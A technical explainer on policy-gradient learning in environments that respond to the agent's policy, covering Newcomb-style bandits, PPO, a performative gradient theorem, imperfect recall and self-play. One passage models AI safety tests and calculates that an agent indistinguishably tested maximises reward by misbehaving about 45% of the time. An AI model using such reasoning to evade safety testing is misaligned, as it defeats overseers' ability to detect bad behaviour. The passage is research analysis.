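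The learner ends up two-boxing from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The average update is negative at every such p, so θ keeps falling and cannot level off at a finite value, where the update would still be negative. As θ falls, p goes to 0 and the income goes to 5, reaching about 5.01 after a hundred updates. A real learner uses sampled rewards, so its updates scatter around this average, but with small steps it stays close to the same path. The average update is also zero at exactly p = 1, where the agent never takes two boxes and so never finds out what two-boxing pays, like the value learner that starts out one-boxing and never experiments.

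Leaving out the response term is sometimes harmless. In Death in Damascus, if the agent goes to Damascus with probability q and Death does so with probability d, the agent's expected reward is 10q(1 − d) + 10(1 − q)d. The derivatives with respect to q and d both equal 10 − 20d when q = d. REINFORCE follows only the first, so it moves in the right direction at half the correct speed and settles on the even mixture, which is the best policy. An ε-greedy value learner cannot settle there. Leaving out the response term gives a worse result than in Newcomb's problem in the bandit where one action's reward is always 1 higher but both rewards fall as p moves away from ½.

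| Bandit | Direct term | Response term | Best policy | Where REINFORCE goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | −5 | +10 | p = 1, earning 10 | p = 0, earning 5 |
| Death in Damascus | 10 − 20d | 10 − 20d | d = ½, earning 5 | d = ½, earning 5 |
| Rewards that fall away from p = ½ | 1 | −200(p − ½) | p = 0.505, earning 0.5025 | p = 1, earning −24 |

In the third bandit, the two terms are +1 and −1 at the best policy, so they cancel. REINFORCE uses only the +1 term, so it moves away from the best policy even if it starts there. It can stop only where the direct term no longer changes the policy, and Mandal shows that this is equivalent to a local form of performative stability. Chen and Huang point out that an optimal policy must be a stationary point of the full derivative, whereas performative stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for optimality.

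### Why baselines, critics and clipping don't help

Practical policy-gradient methods refine REINFORCE in several ways, but none of these refinements recovers the response term. To see why, suppose the environment froze when the agent deployed its current policy. The agent would collect data with the same probabilities as it does now, so any update it calculates from these data and its own scores would have the same average in both cases. The frozen environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the ordinary policy gradient averages to the direct term there, and therefore in the real environment too. As in the car test, data from one deployed policy do not show how the environment would respond to another.

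To reduce noise, the agent can subtract a *baseline* b from each reward before multiplying by the score. The average score is zero at every p, since p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0, so subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged. If b is the policy's average reward, 5 + 5p, the remainder is the advantage, which is −5(1 − p) for one-boxing and 5p for two-boxing. The average of advantage times score is again −5p(1 − p). As with the value learner, a change in p moves both rewards equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

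A *critic* is a second model that learns to predict the expected return from each state, and the agent uses its predictions to calculate advantages. In the Newcomb bandit the critic learns the performative value, 5 + 5p, so its prediction falls from 7.5 to 5 along with the true value. But the agent uses the prediction only as a baseline, which has no effect on the average update. This holds even if the critic lags behind the policy, because its error is the same for both actions. A critic with a separate value for each action could lag by a different amount for each and push the agent towards one-boxing, as out-of-date estimates did for the ε-greedy agent. That push would come from an error, and its size would have no fixed relation to the predictor's response.

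*Clipping* is the distinctive feature of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that makes several updates from each batch of data. For every action in the batch, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. With a typical setting, the objective stops increasing once the ratio for a good action exceeds 1.2 or the ratio for a bad action drops below 0.8. This keeps the new policy near the one that produced the data.

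At p = 0.5 the advantages are −2.5 for one-boxing and +2.5 for two-boxing, so PPO's objective rises as p falls. It stops rising at p = 0.4, where the probability ratios reach the clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The agent then collects a new batch and repeats the process. If it fully optimises the objective for each batch, p falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.28, 0.136 and then 0, and its income falls from 7.5 to 7, 6.4, 5.68 and then 5. Clipping spreads this fall over four batches but does not change the final policy.

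The predictor's response shrinks only in proportion to the step, as the apparent gain does, so small steps do not make the response negligible. Lowering p by 0.1 gives an apparent gain of 0.5 and an ignored loss of 1. Lowering it by 0.01 gives an apparent gain of 0.05 and an ignored loss of 0.1, so the loss is still twice the gain. Small steps do help in an ordinary Markov decision process, where a new policy visits different states from the old one. The error from ignoring this change shrinks with the square of the step, so it is negligible next to the gain when the new policy is close to the old one.

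### The performative policy gradient theorem

The standard derivation of the policy gradient shows where the response term disappears. It writes expected return as a sum over trajectories, the possible sequences of states and actions, of each trajectory's probability times its return. Differentiating the probability produces the derivative of its logarithm. For a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, this logarithm is

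log ρ(s₀) + Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where ρ gives the probabilities of the initial states. In an ordinary Markov decision process only the sum containing π_θ depends on θ. The derivation therefore drops the transition probabilities, and this is very convenient, because the agent can learn without a model of its environment. In a policy-dependent environment, both the transition probabilities and the rewards change with θ, so their derivatives must stay.

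Basu and colleagues, whose paper belongs to the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, keep them and prove a *performative policy gradient theorem*. In its correct form, the derivative of J is the expected discounted sum over time of

- A(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t), the classical term, where A is the advantage in the environment that π_θ induces;
- ∇r_θ(s_t, a_t), the change in the reward for the same action in the same state;
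- γV(s_{t+1}) ∇log P_θ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), the change in the probabilities of the next states, weighted by the discounted future value of each.

The subscript θ marks rewards and transitions in the environment that π_θ induces, and V(s) is the expected return from state s when π_θ both chooses the actions and is the deployed policy. The classical term is the direct term, and the other two make up the response term.

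The preprint by Basu and colleagues gives the weight in the transition term as the advantage A(s_t, a_t) instead of γV(s_{t+1}), which can't be right. The probabilities of the next states always add up to 1, so for a given state and action the average of ∇log P_θ is zero. The advantage does not depend on which next state occurs, so the term also averages to zero. The estimator used in the preprint's learning algorithm, PePG, does not have this problem because it replaces the advantage with the sampled return minus a critic's prediction. The sampled return does depend on the next state, and on average this yields the weight γV(s_{t+1}).

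The bandit version of Newcomb's problem has no transitions, so only the classical term and the reward term contribute to the gradient. The classical term is −5p(1 − p). The average reward of each action, 10p or 5 + 10p, increases with p at a rate of 10, so the reward term is 10p(1 − p). Their sum is 5p(1 − p), which is the correct gradient.

One can also describe the predictor's move as a separate first step in which the agent has nothing to choose. The process moves to a state "full" with probability p and to "empty" with probability 1 − p. The agent then chooses without knowing which state it is in, so the same p applies in both. Now no reward depends on the policy, because one-boxing in the "full" state always pays 10. Ignoring discounting, the "full" state is worth 10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 5p and the "empty" state is worth 5 − 5p. The transition term is

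p(1 − p)(15 − 5p) + (1 − p)(−p)(5 − 5p) = 10p(1 − p),

the same number that the reward term contributed before. Whether the response appears in rewards or in transitions depends on how one describes the problem. With the advantage as the weight, the transition term would be zero, because the agent has no choice in the first step, and the total would be −5p(1 − p), the same wrong answer as REINFORCE.

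The agent can calculate ∇log π_θ because it knows its own policy. It cannot calculate ∇r_θ or ∇log P_θ without knowing how the environment would react to a slightly different policy, and the theorem does not provide that information.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the missing terms in a larger problem, where a simulated lender approves or rejects loan applications from two demographic groups. The lender earns interest on repaid loans and loses the loan when a borrower defaults, and repaid loans add to the borrowers' wealth. People's willingness to apply again depends on how likely the lender is to approve them, so a group that it keeps rejecting gradually stops applying. The paper compares lenders trained with an ordinary policy gradient, soft actor-critic (another standard method) and PePG. The PePG lender did better on every measure in every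 scenario, whereas the ordinary policy gradient lender came to approve almost everyone. This supports the theory, but the researchers wrote the simulated response themselves, and three of them had also developed PePG.

Palit and colleagues argue that the lender does not observe people's willingness to apply, so it cannot add this to the state for an ordinary method to learn about. They add that two policies can agree in every state the lender has visited and still lead to different changes in wealth, and that no trajectory it has collected could distinguish them.

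### Comparing policies that are far apart

A gradient describes only small changes in the policy. For any old policy π′ and new policy π, Basu and colleagues also prove an exact formula, the *performative performance-difference lemma*. The difference in performative value, V(π, π) − V(π′, π′), equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of

A′(s, a) + [r_π(s, a) − r_π′(s, a)] + γ Σ [P_π(s′ | s, a) − P_π′(s′ | s, a)] V_π(s′),

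where the sum is over next states s′. The average is over the states and actions that the new policy would encounter in the old environment, with later steps counting less because of discounting.

The advantage A′(s, a) is defined for the old policy in the old environment. Its average measures what the agent would gain by switching to the new policy if the environment did not react. In an ordinary Markov decision process, this gain is the entire difference. The bracket containing r measures how the reaction changes the reward for the same action in the same state. The sum over next states measures how the reaction changes where the agent goes, weighting each next state by V_π(s′), its value once the new policy is deployed.

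When an agent in the Newcomb bandit switches from always two-boxing to always one-boxing, the advantage part is −5 and the reward part is +10. An ordinary method estimates only the advantage part, so it does not make the switch.

The lemma also limits how much an ordinary method can miss when the environment responds weakly. Suppose rewards and transitions change by at most L_r and L_P times the change in the policy, and no reward exceeds R in absolute value. Basu and colleagues show that the reward and transition parts then add up to at most 2√2/(1 − γ) × [L_r + γL_P R/(1 − γ)] times a measure of the distance between the policies. When L_r and L_P are close to zero, the advantage part is nearly the whole difference. The factor 1/(1 − γ) grows with the agent's horizon, so the bound allows a weak response to matter much more to an agent that looks far ahead.

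For large changes in policy, the split between acting and responding depends on the order of the changes. The lemma changes the agent's actions first and the environment second, and the preprint's appendix gives a version in the opposite order. In Newcomb's problem, both orders give −5 for the change in actions and +10 for the environment's response. The orders disagree in Death in Damascus when an agent switches from always going to Aleppo to always staying in Damascus. If its actions change first, it escapes Death and gains 10, and then Death follows it and it loses 10. If the environment changes first, Death goes to Damascus while the agent is still in Aleppo, so the agent gains 10, and then it joins Death and loses 10. The change in the agent's actions is therefore worth +10 in one order and −10 in the other. For small changes, the difference between the orders is negligible, so the direct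 and response terms are unambiguous.

### Do policy gradients "see" the environment's reaction?

The objective J(θ) includes everything the environment does in response to π_θ, and in Newcomb's problem it is highest at p = 1. The standard estimator uses real returns but calculates only the direct term of the gradient from them, leaving out how the policy changes the environment's response. It is therefore a mistake to claim, as people sometimes do, that reinforcement learning will one-box simply because one-boxing earns more, or that ordinary policy gradients account for the environment's reaction because they follow the gradient of the return the agent really receives.

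The learner in the first table collects evidence that one-boxing raises its income. As p falls from 0.500 to 0.223 and then 0.108, its income falls from 7.50 to 6.11 and then 5.54, so it should be raising p instead. REINFORCE doesn't use this evidence, because each of its updates compares actions under a single policy. To use it, a method would have to compare the average returns of different deployed policies.

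## What the environment reads: the action, the probabilities or a copy of the policy

A learner can sometimes find the best policy without comparing deployed policies. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, ordinary learning methods learn to one-box without modification, and in others they do so once the learner keeps a fuller record of each round. The difference depends on what information the predictor has.

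A program usually draws its random actions with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is determined by a starting number called the seed. Someone who has both the program and the seed can work out which action it will take, while someone who has only the program can calculate the action probabilities or run it with another seed and see what it does. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that such situations are easy to set up with software, because people can copy source code and successful programs normally run in many copies.

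### Foreseeing the action

Suppose the predictor predicts the action the agent will draw and is right with probability c. The transparent box again holds 5 and a full opaque box 10. One-boxing averages 10c. Two-boxing earns 5, plus another 10 whenever the predictor is wrong, which averages 5 + 10(1 − c) = 15 − 10c. Neither average depends on p, so this is an ordinary bandit with no response term to leave out, and one-boxing is the better action once c exceeds 0.75. A value learner learns this by averaging its rewards. REINFORCE's average update is p(1 − p)(20c − 15), which also changes sign at c = 0.75.

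A predictor that reads the probabilities can be as accurate as one that reads the action. The one that Aryal and colleagues study fills the box with probability p(2c − 1) + (1 − c), so it is right about any deterministic policy with probability c. Each policy has the same average income against either predictor, which is 10c at p = 1, 15 − 10c at p = 0, and linear in p between them. But when the predictor reads the probabilities, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one under any fixed policy, whatever the accuracy. Ordinary methods that settle therefore take both boxes even when c = 1.

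| Accuracy, c | Income from always one-boxing | Income from always two-boxing | Action value of one-boxing minus two-boxing, if the predictor foresees the draw | The same difference, if the predictor reads the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 8 | −1 | −5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | +1 | −5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 | −5 |

A predictor may also have the seed in only some rounds. Suppose it predicts the draw perfectly in a share w of rounds and fills the box with probability p in the rest. One-boxing then averages 10w + 10p(1 − w) and two-boxing averages 5 + 10p(1 − w). The performative value is 5 + 5p for every w, so the best policy is to one-box every time, but ordinary methods find it only if w is above ½.

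Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a learner facing a predictor of its actions. The learner is an underwater robot deciding whether to repair a leaking oil well. Not repairing always costs 1,000 less, but the robot's costs are 2,000 lower if the predictor expected a repair. These amounts have the same ratio as the 5 and 10 in the boxes, so the threshold is again an accuracy of 0.75. They ran SARSA for 10,000 rounds at each accuracy and averaged 50 runs. It learned never to repair when the accuracy was near zero and always to repair when it was very high. Around 0.75 it chose at random, which is reasonable because both options then cost 2,500 on average.

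They conclude that unmodified reinforcement learning finds the choice with the highest expected utility. This is true of their simulation, where the prediction matches the robot's choice with a fixed probability. If the other party had known only how often the robot repairs, not repairing would have looked 1,000 better, however accurate the prediction. Bell and colleagues consider it more realistic for others to predict an AI system's probabilities than its choice, because a program can act pseudo-randomly even when others know its source code.

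The reward can also depend on the action because an overseer assigns it after seeing what the agent chose. Oesterheld considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the overseer never sees the money and estimates it from the agent's choice. Suppose the boxes hold Nozick's dollar amounts and the predictor is right 90% of the time. An overseer who treats the choice as evidence of what the boxes contain scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. One who reasons causally takes the contents as fixed and scores two-boxing 1,000 higher. Oesterheld concludes that the overseer's decision theory determines the agent's behaviour in this version. He assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and does not consider learning, but the conclusion should carry over to a learner. If its score depends only on its action, it faces an ordinary bandit and learns to make whichever choice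 the overseer favours.

### Running the policy once

A predictor that has the program but not the seed may run it once and fill the opaque box if that run one-boxes. Call the action in the predictor's run b and the agent's own action a. They are independent draws from the policy π_θ, so the box is full with probability p whatever a is. The average rewards are 10p for one-boxing and 5 + 10p for two-boxing, the same as when the predictor calculates the probabilities. A learner that records only its own actions and rewards can't tell these two predictors apart, and it learns to take both boxes against either.

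But the predictor's run is a draw from the learner's own policy, and the learner can calculate how the probability of that draw changes with θ. Let R(a, b) be the average reward when the agent draws a and the predictor's run gives b. The performative value is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(a) π_θ(b) R(a, b), summed over all a and b.

The product rule gives one term for each of the two probabilities. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the derivative is

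∇J = E[R(a, b) ∇log π_θ(a)] + E[R(a, b) ∇log π_θ(b)].

The left-hand term is the direct term, which ordinary methods estimate. The right-hand term, the response term, is the average of the product of the reward and the score of the predictor's sample. The table shows this calculation at p = 0.5, where all four outcomes are equally likely and the score is +0.5 for one-boxing and −0.5 for two-boxing.

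| Predictor's run, b | Agent's action, a | Reward | Reward × score of a | Reward × score of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 10 | +5 | +5 |
| One box | Two boxes | 15 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| Two boxes | One box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Average | | 7.5 | −1.25 | +2.5 |

The averages add up to +1.25, which is the true gradient, 5p(1 − p), at p = 0.5.

The learner can therefore record each round as an episode with two decisions, b and then a, followed by one reward. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the sum of the scores of all the decisions in an episode, so its average update becomes 5p(1 − p) without any change to the algorithm. It then learns to one-box from any starting value of p strictly between 0 and 1. The learner needs only b and the round it affected, not a model of how the predictor uses b, because the reward already reflects that effect.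 The predictor must also have run the current policy, because changes to that policy don't affect a box filled using an older version.

The estimate gets noisier as the predictor runs the policy more often. Suppose it runs the policy N times and fills the box with probability equal to the share of runs that one-box. The response term still averages 10p(1 − p), but the learner now multiplies the reward by a sum of N scores. At p = 0.5 the average is 2.5, and the standard deviation of a single round's estimate is about 4 for one run and about 47 for a hundred. With very many runs, the share that one-box is almost exactly p, and the record of the runs is of little use to the learner.

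### Full returns and one-step estimates

The fuller record also helps a value learner, but only if it learns from full returns. Suppose the learner treats the predictor's run as one of its own decisions and can't distinguish it from the real one, so it keeps a single estimate for each action. It credits each decision with the reward at the end of the round. At p = 0.5, one-boxing averages 12.5 in the predictor's run and 5 in the real choice, or 8.75 overall. Two-boxing averages 2.5 and 10, or 6.25 overall. One-boxing leads by 2.5 at every p.

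Q-learning and SARSA update each action's value from the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next decision, without waiting for the end of the round. The predictor's run has no immediate reward, and the next decision looks the same whether the run one-boxed or two-boxed, so its update is the same on average for both actions. Only the real choice separates them. Two-boxing then leads by 2.5, so the learner takes both boxes even though the record is complete.

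This problem is known in reinforcement learning. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) illustrates it with two doors, one leading to a treasure and the other to a tiger. Both rooms are completely dark, so an agent that remembers only its latest observation gives them the same value, although they are very different. The paper calls this aliasing and bounds the resulting bias in the critic.

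Many policy-gradient methods, including PPO, blend full returns with one-step estimates. They reduce the credit a decision gets for a later prediction error by a factor λ for each step between them. In this two-decision episode, the response term is therefore multiplied by λ, and the average update is (10λ − 5)p(1 − p) if there is no other discounting. The learner still one-boxes at the common setting of λ = 0.95, but it takes both boxes if λ is below 0.5.

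### The absent-minded driver

An agent's forgetfulness can create the same dependence on its policy. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the standard example in 1997. A driver wants to leave a road at the second of two identical-looking intersections but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. In the online post *absent minded driver dilemma*, leaving at the first intersection is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and driving past both is worth 1. According to the post, only the driver's poor memory links the two decisions, as nobody is predicting him.

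Let p be the probability that the driver continues at an intersection. He must use the same p at both. He leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the value of his policy is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing earns 1 and always leaving earns 0.

The ordinary gradient is exact here. A trip on which the driver continues and then leaves has a payoff of 4 and a summed score of (1 − p) + (−p) = 1 − 2p. A trip on which he continues twice has a payoff of 1 and a summed score of 2(1 − p). Leaving at once has a payoff of 0 and contributes nothing. REINFORCE's average update is therefore

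p(1 − p) × 4(1 − 2p) + p² × 2(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(4 − 6p),

which is the true derivative with respect to θ. There is no response term because the road never changes. The value of continuing does depend on what the driver will do at the next intersection, but that is another of his own decisions, and its score is already in the record.

The driver reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on a share p of trips. If he credits every decision with the payoff of the whole trip, the action values are (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing and 4p/(1 + p) for leaving. Both equal 1.6 at p = 2/3, so the best policy is ratifiable. (The average payoff per trip is only 4/3, but longer trips contain two decisions and so count twice in the action values.) A greedy learner can't keep to this policy, because it picks one action even when the estimates are equal. Once it nearly always continues, leaving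 is worth about 2 and continuing about 1, and once it nearly always leaves, continuing is worth nearly 4 and leaving nearly 0. An ε-greedy agent has the same problem in Death in Damascus. A softmax learner that cools slowly could approach the mixture.

One-step estimates lead to the wrong mixture. Without discounting, SARSA's two estimates both equal 1 at p = 1/3. That policy earns 1 per trip, no more than always continuing.

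Piccione and Rubinstein saw a paradox here. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability 2/3. When he is at an intersection, the chance that it is the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he could now choose a new p for this intersection and any later one, he would maximise 0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p), which gives p = 1/3. So he seems to have a reason to drop his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver's considerations change once he is on the road but deny that this is inconsistent. They argue that he controls only the action he is taking now. If he still continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, continuing now is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. A learner using full returns would find these same two action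 values.

### Memoryless policies and imperfect recall

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied such agents for decades as memoryless policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which several places look like a hall. In those places, the best memoryless policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west otherwise. The survey also describes a 1995 algorithm by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan that finds locally optimal random policies, and notes that finding the best one overall is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected.

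*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) explains why value learning fits these problems poorly. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent doesn't see the full state.) Q-learning produces a deterministic policy, although a random one can do better. A designer can get a random policy by using policy gradients, or by adding a term to the objective that rewards randomness, though this term changes the problem. The paper instead lets the policy change on a fixed cycle. With a cycle of two, the driver would continue at the first intersection and leave at the second, which earns 4. But he can't follow this policy, because he can't keep count of the intersections.

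It is less clear how often randomising helps in practice. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites reports that random memoryless policies beat deterministic ones, but also experiments by Cohen and Parmentier that suggest this may not hold generally. The paper focuses on deterministic policies and finds policy gradients substantially less efficient on the problems it studies.

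Game theorists study the same situations as games with imperfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) connects the gradient to causal decision theory. Suppose an agent following a policy considers changing its action only at the decision it faces now, with everything else held fixed. It doesn't know which of several identical-looking decisions this is, so it weights each by how often the policy would reach it. The resulting causal action value, multiplied by the expected number of visits, equals the partial derivative of the policy's value with respect to that action's probability. For the driver, the expected number of visits is 1 + p and the difference between the action values is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Their product is 4 − 6p, the slope of the policy's value.

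Tewolde and colleagues call a policy a causal equilibrium if it takes only actions with the highest causal action value at every decision it reaches. They prove that causal equilibria are exactly the policies where gradient ascent can stop, because no small permitted change in the probabilities raises the value to first order. The best policy is always a causal equilibrium, but worse policies can be too. In one of their games, with the agent's other choices held fixed, picking L and then R earns 5 and everything else earns 0. Always picking C is an equilibrium because it earns 0 and changing a single decision still earns 0, although mixing L and R equally would earn 1.25. A gradient method that starts exactly at "always C" stays there, because the gain from small changes is proportional to the product of two small probabilities.

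The theorem also explains why it matters whether the learner counts the predictor's run as one of its own decisions. If it does, Newcomb's problem becomes a game with imperfect recall, in which the agent doesn't know whether its choice is the real one or the predictor's test. A causal agent then one-boxes, since its choice might determine the contents of the box. If the learner doesn't count the run, a causal agent two-boxes.

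Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, use this idea to model safety tests. A tester runs an AI agent in simulations that it can't distinguish from reality and deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them. In their simplest example, the deployed agent gets 10 for bad behaviour and 1 for good behaviour, and an agent that fails a test gets 0. The tester makes at most two tests. If each follows with probability 4/5 as long as the agent keeps passing, and g is the probability of good behaviour, the agent's value is

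(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

The bracket on the left is the chance that the agent reaches deployment. The value peaks at about 2.43, when g ≈ 0.55. Always behaving badly (g = 0) earns 2, because one agent in five goes untested. A learner whose records include the tests can find the best mixture, but if g starts below about 0.02, it follows the slope to g = 0. A learner that records only its deployed decisions gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well, so it always ends up at g = 0.

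The same researchers tested optimisation methods on 61 such problems, some with millions of decision points. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy finished only on small ones. In their main table, the gradient-based methods also reached the best value wherever the solver finished. However, the researchers also constructed a problem in which these methods all end up arbitrarily far below the best value. Projected gradient descent matched the highest value found by any method in 44% of the problems. A version of regret matching, which gives each action a probability proportional to how much better it would have done so far than the policy did, managed this in 70%. All these methods calculated the gradient from a complete description of the problem, so the results don't show how well an agent could estimate it from experience.

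### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A program may also meet a copy of itself. Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both cooperate with probability p and draw their actions independently. An agent that cooperates with probability q against an opponent that cooperates with probability p earns

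V(q, p) = 3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p).

When q = p, the income is 1 + 3p − p², which rises steadily from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, so always cooperating is the best policy. The slope, 3 − 2p, is the sum of a direct term, −(1 + p), which is the slope in q, and a response term, 4 − p, which is the slope in p. An ordinary policy gradient uses only the direct term. Because defecting earns 1 + p more than cooperating at every p, this gradient always lowers p, and the income falls to 1.

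The outcome changes if the copies share a random seed as well as a program. They then sample the same action every time. Cooperation yields a reward of 3 and defection yields 1, so ordinary methods learn to cooperate. In this respect, the game is the same as Newcomb's problem with a predictor that foresees the sampled action.

Bell and colleagues observe that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. In their coordination game, both players get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 otherwise, and the ratifiable policies choose a with probability 1, 0 or 1/3. The players always receive the same payoff, so the direct and response terms are equal, at 3p − 1 each, where p is the probability of a. The ordinary gradient therefore has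 the correct sign but half the correct size. From any p below 1/3, following either the ordinary or the full gradient leads to b, where each player gets 1 instead of 2.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-play learner uses a single set of parameters to play both seats, but it still learns to defect if it trains each seat on that seat's own reward. The update for each seat is then that seat's reward times the score of its own action, which averages −(1 + p)p(1 − p), and so does the mean of the two updates. This omits the response term, which is the reward in one seat times the score of the action in the other and averages (4 − p)p(1 − p). The learner has the data to compute this term because it records the decisions in both seats. If it multiplies each reward by the sum of both scores, as it would for a single forgetful agent that makes both decisions, the average update is (3 − 2p)p(1 − p)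 and it learns to cooperate.

Training both seats on the sum of their rewards has the same effect. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Meyer and colleagues simulated, robots that learned from their own costs didn't repair the leaks, and robots that learned from the summed costs did. But a learner trained on the summed reward also goes on repairing when its partner is not a copy and never repairs, because repairing lowers the joint cost from 6,000 to 5,000 even though it raises the learner's own cost from 3,000 to 4,000. Multiplying the learner's own reward by both scores avoids this. A stranger's action probabilities don't depend on the learner's parameters, so the score of the stranger's action is zero, and the learner defects against a stranger while cooperating with its copy.

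## Estimating how the environment responds

A learner that has a record of the predictor's runs can calculate the response term from its own scores. Often no such record exists, because a predictor may read the probabilities from the code, and drivers get used to a fleet of cars without running its software. Without a record, the learner can model the response and differentiate the model, or deploy several policies and compare their rewards.

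### Differentiating a model of the response

PePG, the algorithm of Basu and colleagues, takes the first route and follows their performative policy gradient theorem. In each iteration, it runs the current policy for a batch of trajectories and subtracts a critic's prediction from the return from each step onwards. It multiplies this difference by the sum of the derivatives of two log-probabilities, that of the action taken and that of the state that followed. It then adds the derivative of the reward, averages over the batch, moves θ in the resulting direction and refits the critic. PePG must be given formulas for the derivatives of the rewards and transitions.

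This works well in the Newcomb bandit when the formula is right. If the designer specifies that the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, the average update is the true gradient, 5p(1 − p). Starting from p = 0.5 with a step size of 1, the learner reaches 0.777, 0.892, 0.931 and 0.949 in its first four updates. REINFORCE moves p by the same amounts in the opposite direction, falling to 0.051 after four updates.

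The formula doesn't have to be accurate. Suppose the designer assumes that the probability of a full box rises by k for each unit rise in p, when the true figure is 1. The estimated slope is then 10k − 5, so the learner moves towards one-boxing whenever k is above ½. With Nozick's dollar amounts, any k above 0.001 is enough. But the designer can't estimate k from data collected under a single policy. According to Liu, Li and Wai (2023), in *Two-timescale Derivative Free Optimization for Performative Prediction with Markovian Data*, earlier work on performative prediction often used a separate stage for this. In that stage, the learner fits a model, for instance a linear one, of how the data depend on what it deploys, and then optimises. A linear model is exactly right for Newcomb's predictor but would be badly wrong for one that fills the box only when p exceeds ½.

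Basu and colleagues prove a weaker result for PePG than the convergence to performatively optimal policies that they describe. In the most favourable case, the best policy that PePG finds is within ε + O(1/(1 − γ)) of the optimum. More iterations reduce ε but not the second term. If rewards lie between −R and R, values lie between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). Under the underlying lemma, a policy with zero gradient can fall short of the optimum by as much as R/(1 − γ), which is half the width of that interval. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, values run from −10 to 10 and the permitted shortfall is 10. A policy that earns 0 in every round meets this bound without learning anything, and if rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy meets it.

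That result also holds only for a special family of environments, in which the same parameters set the action probabilities, rewards and transitions. For example, an action's reward is proportional to that action's own parameter. For environments that only vary smoothly with the policy, the permitted shortfall is (1 + C)(L_r + L_P R)/(1 − γ)². L_r and L_P measure how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy, and C, which is at least 1, measures how much more often the optimal policy takes some action than the current one does. In the Newcomb bandit, L_r is 20 and γ is 0, so the permitted shortfall is at least 40, although the best and worst policies differ by only 5. The permitted shortfall shrinks to zero as the response weakens, but an ordinary policy gradient then does nearly as well.

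One step in the preprint's proof for the special family also looks wrong. It bounds the optimal policy's average advantage in the frozen environment by a multiple of the current policy's average advantage there. But a policy's average advantage over its own actions is always zero, so the bound would mean that switching to the optimal policy never increases reward in a frozen environment. This is false in a bandit with two levers that give rewards of 0 and 1, where an agent that chooses by coin toss gains 0.5 on average by switching to the better lever. A different argument might still prove the result.

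The experiments use an 8 × 8 grid in which one agent proposes moves and another accepts or overrides them, depending on the first agent's policy. Over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds, PePG's value rose from around 0 to about 18. A version with a bonus for randomness reached about 11. Two retraining methods, which don't account for the environment's response while they optimise, improved little or not at all. PePG was slightly faster per iteration than one of them and about twice as fast as the other.

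These numbers are hard to interpret. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.5 depending on the cell, plus 0.05 if the second agent intervenes. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total can't exceed 5.5 in size, whether the penalties are counted as negative or positive. The bonus for randomness could explain the 11, because it can add as much as 27.7 at the setting used, but the version that reached 18 had no such bonus. Either the plotted value measures something else or the rewards differed from those described. The ranking of the methods is therefore weaker evidence for PePG than it appears.

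### Comparing nearby deployed policies

Chen and Huang do without a model. Their method is a *zeroth-order* one, meaning that it uses measured values of the objective and no derivatives. Each update has four steps:

1. Pick a random direction u in which to change the policy. The changes to the action probabilities in each state have to add up to zero.
2. Deploy π + δu, for a small δ, and measure its performative value. Do the same with π − δu.
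3. Multiply the difference by u and repeat for N random directions. The average, multiplied by the number of free probabilities and divided by 2δ, estimates the gradient.
4. In each state, find the action with the highest estimated gradient. Move the policy a fraction β of the way towards one that takes this action almost always and every other action with a small probability Δ.

The last step is the Frank-Wolfe method, a standard way to improve the objective while staying within the set of valid policies. The estimate in the third step includes the response term because each value comes from the environment that the policy induces.

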